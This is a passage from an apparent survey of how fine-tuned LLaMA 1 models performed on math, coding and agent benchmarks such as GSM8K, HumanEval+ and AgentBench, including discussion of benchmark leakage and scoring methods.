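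Still, the smaller models improved when trained on their own solutions, the 7B model from 35.9 to 41.7 and the 13B model from 43.0 to 49.1. The 33B model gained nothing. On average, 89 of its 100 solutions to each training problem were correct, compared with 53 for the 7B model, but they contained only 2.8 distinct lists of equations, compared with 5.3. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the 33B model had largely memorised the human solutions and kept repeating them.

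The variety of the training examples mattered more than their number. Keeping duplicates increased the training set from 47,000 examples to about 400,000, but lowered the 13B model's score from 49.1 to 46.9. It raised the 7B model's score slightly, from 41.7 to 43.6. For the 7B model, sampling 12 solutions per problem worked as well as sampling 100.

To get more variety, Yuan and colleagues pooled solutions from four models, which gave them about 13 distinct solutions per problem. Training on this pool produced the scores of 49.3 at 7B and 52.1 at 13B. Two of the four models were Llama 2 models, so these LLaMA 1 scores depend partly on Llama 2 training data. Without that data, the 7B model's best score was 43.9, after training on half of its own solutions with the duplicates left in.

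The 65B model scored 59.0 with one pooled dataset and 59.7 with a slightly larger one, compared with 59.3 without either. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so these differences could be due to chance. The gap between the smallest and largest LLaMA 1 models was 40 points before tuning and about 10 afterwards.

Wang and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 at 76.0 on GSM8K. The best fine-tuned models closed 59% of the gap between base LLaMA 1 and that score at 7B and 13B, 55% at 33B and 35% at 65B. They closed less of the gap to GPT-4's published 92.0: 47% at 7B, 46% at 13B, 40% at 33B and 21% at 65B. These figures are rough because the scores come from different setups.

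Fine-tuning the 7B model on the training set took 0.6 GPU-hours, and sampling 100 solutions per problem from it took another 10, compared with 82,000 for pretraining.

Many of the remaining errors came from misreading the question. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. A tuned LLaMA model misread 150% as 15% and put the new value at $92,000. It then calculated 92,000 − 80,000 − 50,000 as 42,000 instead of −38,000. The misreading and the arithmetic error need different fixes.

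### Goat and long arithmetic

Liu and Low (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B only for arithmetic, using about a million calculations generated by a Python script. The resulting model, Goat, beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on calculations with large numbers.

LLaMA splits numbers into single digits, which suited arithmetic. GPT-4 splits 74815 into 748 and 15, but 7481 into 748 and 1. The token 748 therefore stands for 74,800 in one number and 7,480 in the other, which makes it harder to line up digits. Liu and Low trained five other families of open models on the same data, and all of them did poorly, even on addition. Those models also differ from LLaMA in other ways, such as their pretraining, so this doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. However, GPT-4's errors are consistent with the tokenization explanation. It added two 16-digit numbers correctly 94.1% of the time, but only 9.4% of the time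 when one number had 16 digits and the other had 8.

Digit tokens were enough for Goat to add and subtract in one go. Long multiplication was different: without intermediate steps, accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers stayed at zero. Liu and Low therefore trained the model to write out a chain of easier operations:

397 × 4429 = 4429 × (300 + 90 + 7)
= 4429 × 300 + 4429 × 90 + 4429 × 7
= 1,328,700 + 398,610 + 31,003
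= 1,727,310 + 31,003
= 1,758,313

They then removed the steps one at a time and found that adding the terms one by one was crucial, while the first two lines made little difference. Division works similarly, by repeatedly subtracting multiples of the divisor.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on some of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-4 (May 2023) | Goat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits + 4 digits | 98.8 | 98.3 |
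| 16 digits + 8 digits | 9.4 | 97.1 |
| 16 digits − 16 digits | 59.6 | 96.3 |
| 3 digits × 3 digits | 30.3 | 97.8 |
| 5 digits × 5 digits | 0.0 | 96.7 |
| 12 digits ÷ 6 digits | 0.0 | 89.3 |

Goat beat GPT-4 on 22 of the 32 tasks, tied on 7 and lost on 3. All three losses were in adding or subtracting three- or four-digit numbers, by half a point or less. The comparison is somewhat unfair in multiplication and division, where Goat wrote out steps and GPT-4 answered directly. Liu and Low also asked GPT-4 to solve the problems step by step, which helped only slightly. Giving it worked examples of Goat's method helped more.

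Goat's arithmetic results are little evidence about its ability to solve word problems. GPT-4 got every five-digit multiplication wrong and still solved 92% of GSM8K, because grade-school problems rarely involve large numbers. The hardest calculation in the problem about Mrs. Lim's cows is 176 × $3.50, and the hard part is working out that this is the calculation to do. Goat's training questions stated the calculation outright, so it never had to work that out. Liu and Low mention word problems as a potential use of their method but report no results on them. Goat's skill was also narrow within arithmetic, and its accuracy at addition fell as the numbers grew beyond the 16 digits it had trained on.

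### Competition problems and the Llama 2 models

MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, covers seven subjects, including number theory and geometry. The LLaMA 1 models scored between 2.9 and 10.6 on it without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on GSM8K would probably have changed those scores very little. The best evidence for this comes from Llama 2. In *MetaMath* (2023), Yu, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the GSM8K training set, which raised its GSM8K score from 14.6 to 41.6 but its MATH score only from 2.5 to 3.0. When fine-tuned on 240,000 examples derived from GSM8K, the same model reached 64.4 on GSM8K and 5.7 on MATH. *MuggleMath* (2023) likewise reports that more GSM8K-derived data gives little or no help on MATH.

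General chat training didn't raise math scores much either. Yu and colleagues list Vicuna-13B at 5.0 on MATH, compared with 3.9 for the untuned 13B models of both LLaMA 1 and Llama 2. They don't give Vicuna's version, but the gain is the same whichever of the two it was built on.

Training on MATH itself helped more, though it took a lot of data. Llama 2 7B scored only 4.7 after fine-tuning on the benchmark's 7,500 training problems. After fine-tuning on 155,000 examples derived from those problems, it scored 17.7, about half of GPT-3.5's 34.1.

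Yu and colleagues made these examples with GPT-3.5, which wrote new solutions and rewrote the questions. Some of the new questions are backward versions, which give the original answer and ask for one of the original numbers. For example, if James buys 5 packs of beef at 4 pounds each and $5.50 a pound, he pays $110. In the backward version, he buys x packs and pays $110, and the problem is to find x. *WizardMath* also starts from the two training sets, but uses a language model to make the problems easier or harder.

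MetaMath and WizardMath produced the best-known math scores of 2023 from open models, but both projects used Llama 2, not LLaMA 1. The table gives the 2023 scores that Yu and colleagues list.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 14.6 | 2.5 |
| WizardMath 7B | 54.9 | 10.7 |
| MetaMath 7B | 66.5 | 19.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, untuned | 56.8 | 13.5 |
| WizardMath 70B | 81.6 | 22.7 |
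| MetaMath 70B | 82.3 | 26.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 42.5 |

Llama 2 derivatives caught up with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K in 2023 but remained well behind it on MATH. A later edition of *WizardMath* reports scores of 92.8 on GSM8K and 58.6 on MATH for its 70B model. Mistaking those scores for 2023 results would make that year's open models seem much better than they were.

The MetaMath results also help explain why LLaMA 1 65B stalled near 60. Yuan and colleagues' method took Llama 2 70B only to 64.8, some 17 points below MetaMath 70B. The obvious difference is that MetaMath's data had new questions. When Yu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, adding 20,000 solutions to a set that already had 80,000 raised the score by 0.1 points, while adding 20,000 backward questions instead raised it by more than 2. The training data may therefore have limited the 65B model's score as much as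 the model itself did.

### Were the gains real?

A high score on GSM8K can come from legitimate training on the benchmark's training set or from leakage, which means training on the test problems themselves and makes the score worthless. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its "clean" Llama 2 7B has trained on 660 problems from the training set, and the model becomes "contaminated" only after training on 660 test problems.

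Severe leakage is easy to spot. A small Llama 2 model that *ConStat* (2024) deliberately contaminated scored 92% on GSM8K, as high as GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues' results show nothing similar, but milder leakage would be harder to spot.

Another check is to measure a model's loss, its average error in predicting each token, which tends to be lower on text it has trained on. For Llama 2 7B, the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) reports losses of 1.50 on GSM8K's training problems, 1.49 on its test problems and 1.49 on similar problems written by GPT-4, so the model shows no sign of having seen either GSM8K set. Qwen-7B had a loss of 0.78 on the training problems and 1.33 on the test problems, which suggests that it had trained on the former. The Llama 2 result is only indirect evidence about LLaMA 1, which Meta pretrained separately. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds signs that GSM8K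 text leaked into the pretraining data of four newer models, so the result is not a guide to newer models either.

The most direct test is to write new problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. They matched the new set, called GSM1k, to the old one in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When 19 annotators tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set doesn't seem to be harder.

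Zhang and colleagues didn't test any LLaMA 1 model. The closest match is Xwin-Math, a family of Llama 2 models tuned for math.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 14.1 | 11.6 | −2.5 |
| Xwin-Math 7B | 55.2 | 49.2 | −6.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, untuned | 23.6 | 24.6 | +1.1 |
| Xwin-Math 13B | 66.0 | 59.6 | −6.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, untuned | 55.2 | 54.4 | −0.8 |
| Xwin-Math 70B | 80.6 | 77.2 | −3.4 |
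| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |

By these figures, most of the improvement was real. Xwin-Math 13B beat its base model by 42.4 points on GSM8K and by 35.0 on the new problems in GSM1k, so about 83% of the gain carried over. At 7B and 70B, about 90% did. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, so GSM8K made the tuned models look closer to them than they were. Xwin-Math 13B closed 81% of the gap between its base model and GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, and 69% on GSM1k.

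The drops don't prove leakage. Across all the models they tested, Zhang and colleagues found that those more likely to generate the GSM8K test problems word for word tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, and one model with a 7-point drop was relatively unlikely to generate them. Developers can also overfit by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a gap could come from a difference between the two sets that the matching missed. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues used worked examples from outside GSM8K, Xwin-Math's drops shrank to 3.3 points at 7B, 4.2 at 13B and 0.5 at 70B.

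Some later tests use altered versions of existing problems instead of new ones, and their results need careful interpretation. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reran one such benchmark, GSM-Symbolic. Microsoft's small phi-2 model fell from 60.0 to 39.7, a drop far too large to be chance. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 69.0 to 61.1, but that drop is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

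The size of any drop in LLaMA 1's accuracy on new problems can only be guessed from related models. If Yuan and colleagues' best 7B model lost the same 6 percentage points as Xwin-Math 7B, it would solve about 43% of new grade-school problems, roughly four times the untuned model's score on GSM8K.

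## Code generation

Fine-tuning added fewer points to LLaMA 1's coding scores than to its math scores. WizardLM-30B, one of the strongest LLaMA 1 derivatives at programming, solved 37.8% of HumanEval's problems on the first attempt, while its base model solved 21.7%. StarCoder, a model half that size that the BigCode project had trained mainly on code, scored 33.6% without any instruction tuning and 57.3% with it. (All HumanEval scores below are pass@1.)

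### Tuning on programming requests

The simplest way to improve LLaMA's coding was to repeat Alpaca's method with programming tasks. Sahil Chaudhary did this for Code Alpaca, replacing Alpaca's seed tasks with ones about code and using text-davinci-003 to generate more. This produced about 20,000 examples for less than $200. One example is an instruction to change a database query so that it returns only distinct elements, with the query supplied as input.

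Chaudhary trained the 7B and 13B LLaMA on these examples but released neither the weights nor any benchmark scores. The best substitute for those scores comes from Wang and colleagues, who tuned the 13B LLaMA on the same dataset and raised its score from 16.2 to 21.3.

A larger and more varied dataset didn't necessarily help more. FSoft-AI4Code's *CodeCapybara* (2023) combined Code Alpaca's examples with about 52,000 from programming competitions. It also added human-written functions in ten programming languages, for which GPT-3.5 wrote matching requests. The tuned 7B model scored 11.1 and the untuned one 9.7, a difference of about two problems out of 164, which could easily be chance.

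### How WizardLM made instructions harder

*WizardLM* observes that people write mostly easy instructions, partly because writing hard ones is tiring. Its method, Evol-Instruct, has a language model rewrite easy instructions into harder ones over several rounds.

The starting pool is Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. In each round, the algorithm picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction and sends the prompt and instruction to GPT-3.5. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general terms with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps or attaching complicated input such as code. The sixth has GPT-3.5 write a new instruction in the same field but on a rarer topic. For example, a request for a function that reverses a string might gain the condition that punctuation stays in place, and in the next round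 a requirement to handle several lines at once.

The prompt that adds a constraint allows only 10 to 20 extra words, so the difficulty rises gradually. *WizardLM* justifies this limit by arguing that a training set full of extremely complex instructions would make the model worse at ordinary ones.

GPT-3.5 then answers each new instruction, and a filter removes the instruction if GPT-3.5 judges that it adds nothing to the original, or if it copies phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the rewriting prompt. The filter also removes it if the answer has no content, or is shorter than 80 words and contains "sorry", which usually means that GPT-3.5 had difficulty answering. The original instruction then goes back into the pool for another try. Four rounds took about 624,000 requests to GPT-3.5 and produced 250,000 instructions, of which the researchers used 70,000 to train the 7B model.

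WizardLM's GitHub page reports HumanEval scores of 19.1 for the 7B model, 24.0 for the 13B and 37.8 for the 30B. These are 8.6, 8.2 and 16.1 points higher than the untuned models' scores, but the comparison is imperfect because the WizardLM team tested its own models and took the untuned scores from Meta. The gain at 30B is more than twice the 6 points that Wang and colleagues got from ShareGPT at the same size, and WizardLM-30B also beat their best 65B model (30.8).

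According to the same GitHub page, WizardLM-30B achieved 97.8% of ChatGPT's performance on the team's own test set, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its HumanEval score was 79% of the one OpenAI published for GPT-3.5, and about half of the one other researchers later measured for GPT-3.5.

Later WizardLM scores do not always come from LLaMA 1 derivatives. Version 1.2 of the 13B model scored 36.6, far above version 1.0's 24.0, but WizardLMTeam's *WizardLM 13B V1.2* lists Llama 2 13B as its base model.

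### What code in pretraining added

*WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied Evol-Instruct to models already trained on large amounts of code. It started from Code Alpaca's examples and changed the rewriting prompts to suit programming. One new prompt supplies faulty code as a misleading reference, and another requires a more efficient program. Three rounds produced about 78,000 examples.

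This makes it possible to compare the effect of similar tuning on different base models.

| Base model | Untuned | Tuned model | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 13B | 15.8 | WizardLM-13B v1.0 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| StarCoder 15B | 33.6 | WizardCoder 15B | 57.3 | 23.7 |
| LLaMA 1 33B | 21.7 | WizardLM-30B v1.0 | 37.8 | 16.1 |
| Code Llama Python 34B | 53.7 | WizardCoder 34B | 71.5 | 17.8 |

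At the larger size, tuning added nearly the same amount to both base models. WizardCoder 34B scored 33.7 points higher than WizardLM-30B, but their base models were already 32.0 points apart. At the smaller size, the gap grew from 17.8 points before tuning to 33.3 after. Some of that increase must come from the data, since WizardCoder's examples were all about programming and WizardLM's were not.

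Researchers tuned both LLaMA 13B and StarCoder on Code Alpaca's dataset, which allows a cleaner comparison. LLaMA gained 5 points, while StarCoder gained 12, from 33.6 to 45.7. The setups weren't identical, but the results suggest that pretraining on code gives a model a higher starting point and lets it benefit more from the same examples.

Meta released Code Llama in August 2023 after training Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens, 85% of them from code, according to *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025). Fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens. WizardCoder's 200 training steps, each with 512 examples of up to 2,048 tokens, used at most 210 million tokens, or 0.04% of Code Llama's 500 billion.

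The 7B Code Llama scored 33.5 without instruction tuning, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023). This is about 10 points more than either WizardLM-13B or the untuned LLaMA 65B. Llama 2's better general pretraining explains only part of the difference, since the 70B Llama 2 scored 29.9 and the 34B Code Llama scored 48.8. When Touvron and colleagues introduced LLaMA, they had pointed to further training on code as a way to improve scores, noting that it had raised Google's PaLM from 26.2 to 36.

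OpenAI's own work also ties HumanEval scores closely to pretraining. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how the company predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of the problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computation. The formula is

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k),

where C is the training computation and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. More computation brings the left side closer to zero, and so the pass rate closer to 100%.

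Tuning still added 24 points to StarCoder's score. Luo and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from harder examples or just more examples, by training separate models on the original examples and on each round of rewrites, with about 20,000 examples each time. The model trained on the original examples scored 45.7, and those trained on the four rounds of rewrites scored between 51.2 and 56.1. The first round did best, so repeated rewriting doesn't seem to have made each new batch more useful, although combining rounds helped. The answers may explain part of the improvement, since text-davinci-003 wrote the original Code Alpaca answers and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers to the harder requests.

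Using a stronger model for the rewriting raised the score surprisingly little. When Luo and colleagues used Code Llama's 34B chat version to do the rewriting, the tuned 34B model scored 70.1, compared with 73.2 when they used GPT-3.5 and 73.8 when they used GPT-4. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on an OpenAI model doing the rewriting, though the original Code Alpaca examples did come from one.

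### EvalPlus and programs that only look correct

HumanEval can accept a wrong program if its tests miss the error. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a system called EvalPlus to find such errors. They used it to expand the benchmark into HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems but an average of 764 tests per problem instead of 9.6. (The original paper counts 7.7. Liu and colleagues' average includes four problems that each run over 100 randomly generated checks.)

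EvalPlus shows ChatGPT a correct solution and some existing tests, and asks for inputs likely to expose mistakes. This gives about 30 inputs per problem. A program then produces around 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a string. For 83 of the problems, hand-written conditions exclude inputs the function isn't meant to handle. Finally, EvalPlus runs the tested model's program and the correct solution on every input and compares the outputs.

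One of the problems asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program had the same bug as this one:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the body solves the problem. The second line converts the sorted list back into a set, perhaps to make sure there are no duplicates, but a Python set doesn't keep its elements in sorted order.

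The original tests include the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], for which the program returns the correct answer, [2, 3], only by luck. The standard version of Python orders small whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8, so 2 comes out before 3. One of the added tests uses [6, 8, 1] for both lists. Because 8 has a remainder of 0, it comes out first, and the program returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

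Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid but rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. The team rewrote the faulty solutions before using them for comparison.

The table shows how the models did when they always chose the most likely next token.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
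|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.2 | 63.4 | 16 |
| WizardCoder 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 14 |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 | 15 |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1 | 29.3 | 8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.5 | 15.2 | 2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.6 | 11.0 | 1 |

Vicuna's score fell the least under the stricter tests, mostly because it was already low. The 13B model passed the original tests on 27 problems and the stricter ones on 25, while GPT-3.5 went from 120 to 104. Vicuna's drop was also smaller as a share of its original score (7% against 13%), probably because it solved mainly the easiest problems, such as adding two numbers, which have few special cases to get wrong. The stricter tests narrowed the gap between the two models from 93 problems to 79, but GPT-3.5 still solved about four times as many.

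Vicuna-13B's original score is within one or two problems of the 15.8 that Meta reported for the untuned LLaMA 13B. Other researchers also found that tuning the 13B model on chatbot conversations left its first-attempt score about the same. Liu and colleagues cite the first release of Vicuna, so they most likely tested the LLaMA 1 version.

In June, sharifshameem (2023) complained, as many did, that the gap between LLaMA fine-tunes and OpenAI's models on HumanEval+ was "massive". Several replies objected that the comparison left out StarCoder and WizardCoder. Both positions were reasonable, since the open models closest to GPT-3.5 at coding were not LLaMA 1 derivatives.

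### Two sets of scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Using the original tests, Liu and colleagues measured scores more than 20 points above those OpenAI reported in March 2023, which were 48.1 for GPT-3.5 and 67.0 for GPT-4. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* also lists a second, higher pair of scores, 68.9 and 82.

OpenAI's HumanEval score for GPT-4 probably differs from outside researchers' scores partly because OpenAI tested the base model, before the training with human feedback that turned it into an assistant. Outside researchers could test only the assistant, and OpenAI updated its models during the year. Luo and colleagues therefore kept the two kinds of score apart, using OpenAI's published figures in one comparison and results from the latest versions in another.

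Scores also depend on how the model generates programs. Liu and colleagues got 73.2 for WizardCoder 34B when it always chose the most likely token, but 61.6 when it sampled with a little randomness (a temperature of 0.2). Luo and colleagues got 71.5 at the same temperature, so two measurements of one model can differ by about 10 points even at the same temperature setting.

The choice of score changes the answer to how far LLaMA 1 derivatives had come. With OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5, WizardLM-30B closed

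(37.8 − 21.7) / (48.1 − 21.7) = 16.1 / 26.4 ≈ 61%

of the gap. With the 73.2 that Liu and colleagues measured, it closed 16.1 / 51.5, or 31%. For GPT-4 the share falls from 36% to 24%, and for WizardLM-13B and GPT-3.5 it falls from 25% to 14%.

The later scores are a better basis for comparison because they describe the models people could use. Using them also avoids a mistake the WizardLM team made in August 2023, when it announced that WizardCoder 34B had surpassed the March version of GPT-4 with a score of 73.2. The team was comparing that score with the 67.0 OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored 88.4 in the setup where WizardCoder scored 73.2.

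HumanEval+ wouldn't reveal whether OpenAI's newer models had trained on HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues put on GitHub in 2021, because a model that had memorised a correct solution would pass the added tests too.

### What short functions leave out

Large gains on HumanEval didn't carry over fully to other programming tasks. Tuning raised StarCoder's score by 24 points on HumanEval, but by only 5 to 18 points in eight other programming languages. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, its score rose only from 26.0 to 29.2 when the model had to complete a program. DS-1000's format doesn't suit instruction-tuned models, which may account for some of the difference. Still, results like these support the decision not to train Code Llama's foundation models on synthetic exercises, because, as *Code Llama* explains, such data risked limiting the models to simple problems like HumanEval's.

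The closed models also did poorly on harder problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode but only 3 of 45 hard ones. GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the easy problems and none of the hard ones.

These are still self-contained puzzles, whereas most professional programming involves changing existing software. *SWE-bench* (2023) tests this with 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the project's code and a description of an issue, such as a bug report, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. It may need to find the relevant files among many and make consistent changes across several. A HumanEval problem, by contrast, specifies exactly which function to write and fits on part of a page.

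When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues, or about 45. GPT-4 resolved 1.74%, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). Two fine-tuned models released with the benchmark, called SWE-Llama, were based on Code Llama, as *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) notes, so their results don't directly measure LLaMA 1. LLaMA 1's context would often have been too short to hold even the files that needed editing. The gap between LLaMA 1 derivatives and GPT-4 on real software work was hard to measure in 2023 because GPT-4 itself scored close to zero.

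HumanEval has since become too easy for the strongest models, whose scores were near the maximum by 2025. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists a system using GPT-4o at 94.5 on HumanEval and 86.0 on HumanEval+. *Vibe Coding* puts frontier models at 95% or above on the original test and attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the dataset. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) treats even HumanEval+ as useful only for comparison with earlier work. Some researchers still use the original for controlled experiments because its problems and tests never change, as in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). It also remains informative about LLaMA 1 derivatives, which scored far below the maximum.

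By September 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench, was 97.0%. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing a group of problems that models often failed and finding that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

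## AgentBench: acting over many turns

An agent has to act, look at the result and choose its next action, perhaps dozens of times. GSM8K and HumanEval don't test this, and LLaMA 1 derivatives were further behind GPT-3.5 on agent tasks than in math or short programs. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu et al., 2023) tested 27 models in eight interactive environments. The best LLaMA 1 derivative, Vicuna-33B, got an overall score of 0.73, compared with 2.32 for GPT-3.5 and 4.01 for GPT-4.

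### How the loop works

An environment is a program that a model can act on through text, such as a Linux shell or a simulated shop. It first gives the model instructions and a task. Each turn then has three steps:

1. The model reads the instructions and the conversation so far, which ends with the latest observation (the environment's output).
2. It writes a thought, which is a short chain of thought, and one action, such as a shell command.
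3. The test software finds the action in the model's text, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation as the next observation.

The loop ends when the model finishes the task, submits an answer or reaches the turn limit. In some environments it also ends as soon as the software can't interpret the model's output.

Formally, Liu and colleagues treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function T: S × A → S, which gives the state that follows each action. It also has a reward function, a set of task instructions and a set of observations. "Partially observable" means that the model receives an observation instead of the whole state. In a shell, for example, it receives the contents of a directory only after it runs a command to list them.

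An early mistake can ruin every later turn, but the environment's feedback gives the model a chance to recover. In one database task, Claude 2 got an error after writing a query with a column name that contained spaces. It put the column name in backticks, got a second error about the table name, fixed that too, and the query ran. Models that could correct their queries like this scored much higher on the database tasks.

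### Eight environments

Liu and colleagues built five of the environments and adapted the other three from existing benchmarks. The household tasks come from ALFWorld, web shopping from WebShop and web browsing from Mind2Web.

| Environment | What the model does | Approximate turns | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Runs commands in a Linux shell | 8 | Problems solved |
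| Database | Runs SQL queries on tables | 5 | Problems solved |
| Knowledge graph | Uses seven tools to query Freebase, a store of about 3 billion facts | 15 | Overlap with the correct answers (F1) |
| Card game | Plays a team of four fish against a simple program | 30 | Mostly games won, partly damage dealt |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story | 25 | Key points discovered |
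| Household | Finds, cleans and moves objects in a simulated home | 35 | Tasks completed |
| Web shopping | Searches a simulated shop with about a million products | 5 | Match between purchase and request |
| Web browsing | Chooses the next click or entry on a recorded web page | 10 | Correct steps |

The web-browsing score counts each step separately, so one mistake doesn't affect the score for the other steps. Liu and colleagues chose this measure because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

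The operating-system environment, which has 144 problems, is the closest to real computer work. For about half of them, annotators with programming backgrounds picked difficult questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and turned them into tasks, spending about two hours on each. GPT-4 generated most of the others, and Liu and colleagues kept only those that passed automatic checks.

Each problem starts in a fresh copy of the Ubuntu operating system. The prompt allows three actions: running a command, submitting an answer, or declaring the task finished. It includes one solved example, which asks how many files are in the directory /etc. The example begins with a command that prints the directory's contents, but the output is too long and the environment cuts it off. The next thought notes this, and the next command counts the entries instead of printing them:

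```bash
ls -1 /etc | wc -l
```

The shell returns 220, and the example ends with that number as the submitted answer. This is too high, because the command also counts subdirectories. The model then gets its own problem, such as counting the non-empty directories inside /etc, and has eight turns to solve it.

A series of scripts checks the result. If o₀ is the model's answer, the k-th script computes

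o_k = f_k(o₀, o₁, …, o_(k−1)),

so each script can use the answer and the output of all the earlier scripts. One script might work out the correct count, for instance, and the next might compare it with the model's. When the task is to change something, such as making files read-only, the scripts inspect the system instead. The model gets credit only if every script succeeds.

### The scoring rule

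The average score across all 27 models was 30.7 in web shopping but only 3.5 on the puzzles, so web shopping would dominate a plain average of the eight scores. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average for that environment and take the mean of the eight results:

overall score = (1/8) · Σ (model's score / average score of all tested models).

A model that matched the average on every task would score 1. The table gives the averages and the scores of the five models known to be LLaMA 1 derivatives.

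| Environment | Average | Koala-13B | Guanaco-33B | WizardLM-30B v1.0 | Guanaco-65B | Vicuna-33B v1.3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 13.9 | 8.3 | 15.3 | 32.6 | 42.4 |
| Database | 13.0 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 36.7 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 25.9 | 58.8 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 33.7 | 74.5 |
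| Puzzles | 3.5 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 16.6 |
| Household | 13.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 78.0 |
| Web shopping | 30.7 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| **Overall** | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 2.32 | 4.01 |

For Vicuna-33B, the first term is 15.3 / 10.8 = 1.42, and all eight together give

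(1.42 + 0.85 + 0.09 + 1.36 + 0.29 + 0.46 + 0.78 + 0.60) / 8 = 0.73.

For GPT-4, the same calculation gives

(3.93 + 2.46 + 4.23 + 6.21 + 4.74 + 6.00 + 1.99 + 2.50) / 8 = 4.01.

This rule gives a lot of weight to small differences in environments where most models fail. One point on the puzzles adds as much to the overall score as almost nine points in web shopping. Koala's 4.4 on the puzzles makes up 46% of its overall score, even though Koala found fewer than one in twenty of the key points.

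### What LLaMA 1 derivatives could do

AgentBench didn't include an untuned LLaMA 1 model, so the exact share of the gap that tuning closed is unknown. For Vicuna-33B, it was at most 31% (0.73 / 2.32) of the gap to GPT-3.5 and 18% of the gap to GPT-4. These limits assume that the untuned 33B model would have scored zero, and any higher score would make the shares smaller.

Vicuna-33B came closest to the closed models in the operating-system environment. It solved 22 of the 144 problems, while GPT-3.5 solved 47 and GPT-4 solved 61. The commands are usually short, and a single one can sometimes solve the problem.

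Vicuna-33B did far worse on the knowledge graph task, scoring 1.2 against 25.9 for GPT-3.5 and 58.8 for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues kept only questions that require at least five tool calls, and the later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, to find out who designed a certain kind of rocket engine, a model has to look up the engines that use a given fuel and those that use a given cycle, identify the engines on both lists, and then find the designer.

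Errors compound over these steps, as they do in word problems. If each question took exactly five independent steps and the scores were simple success rates, GPT-4 would get about 90% of its steps right (0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59), GPT-3.5 about 76% and Vicuna-33B about 41%. A model that gets about half as many steps right as GPT-4 can therefore score a fiftieth as high.

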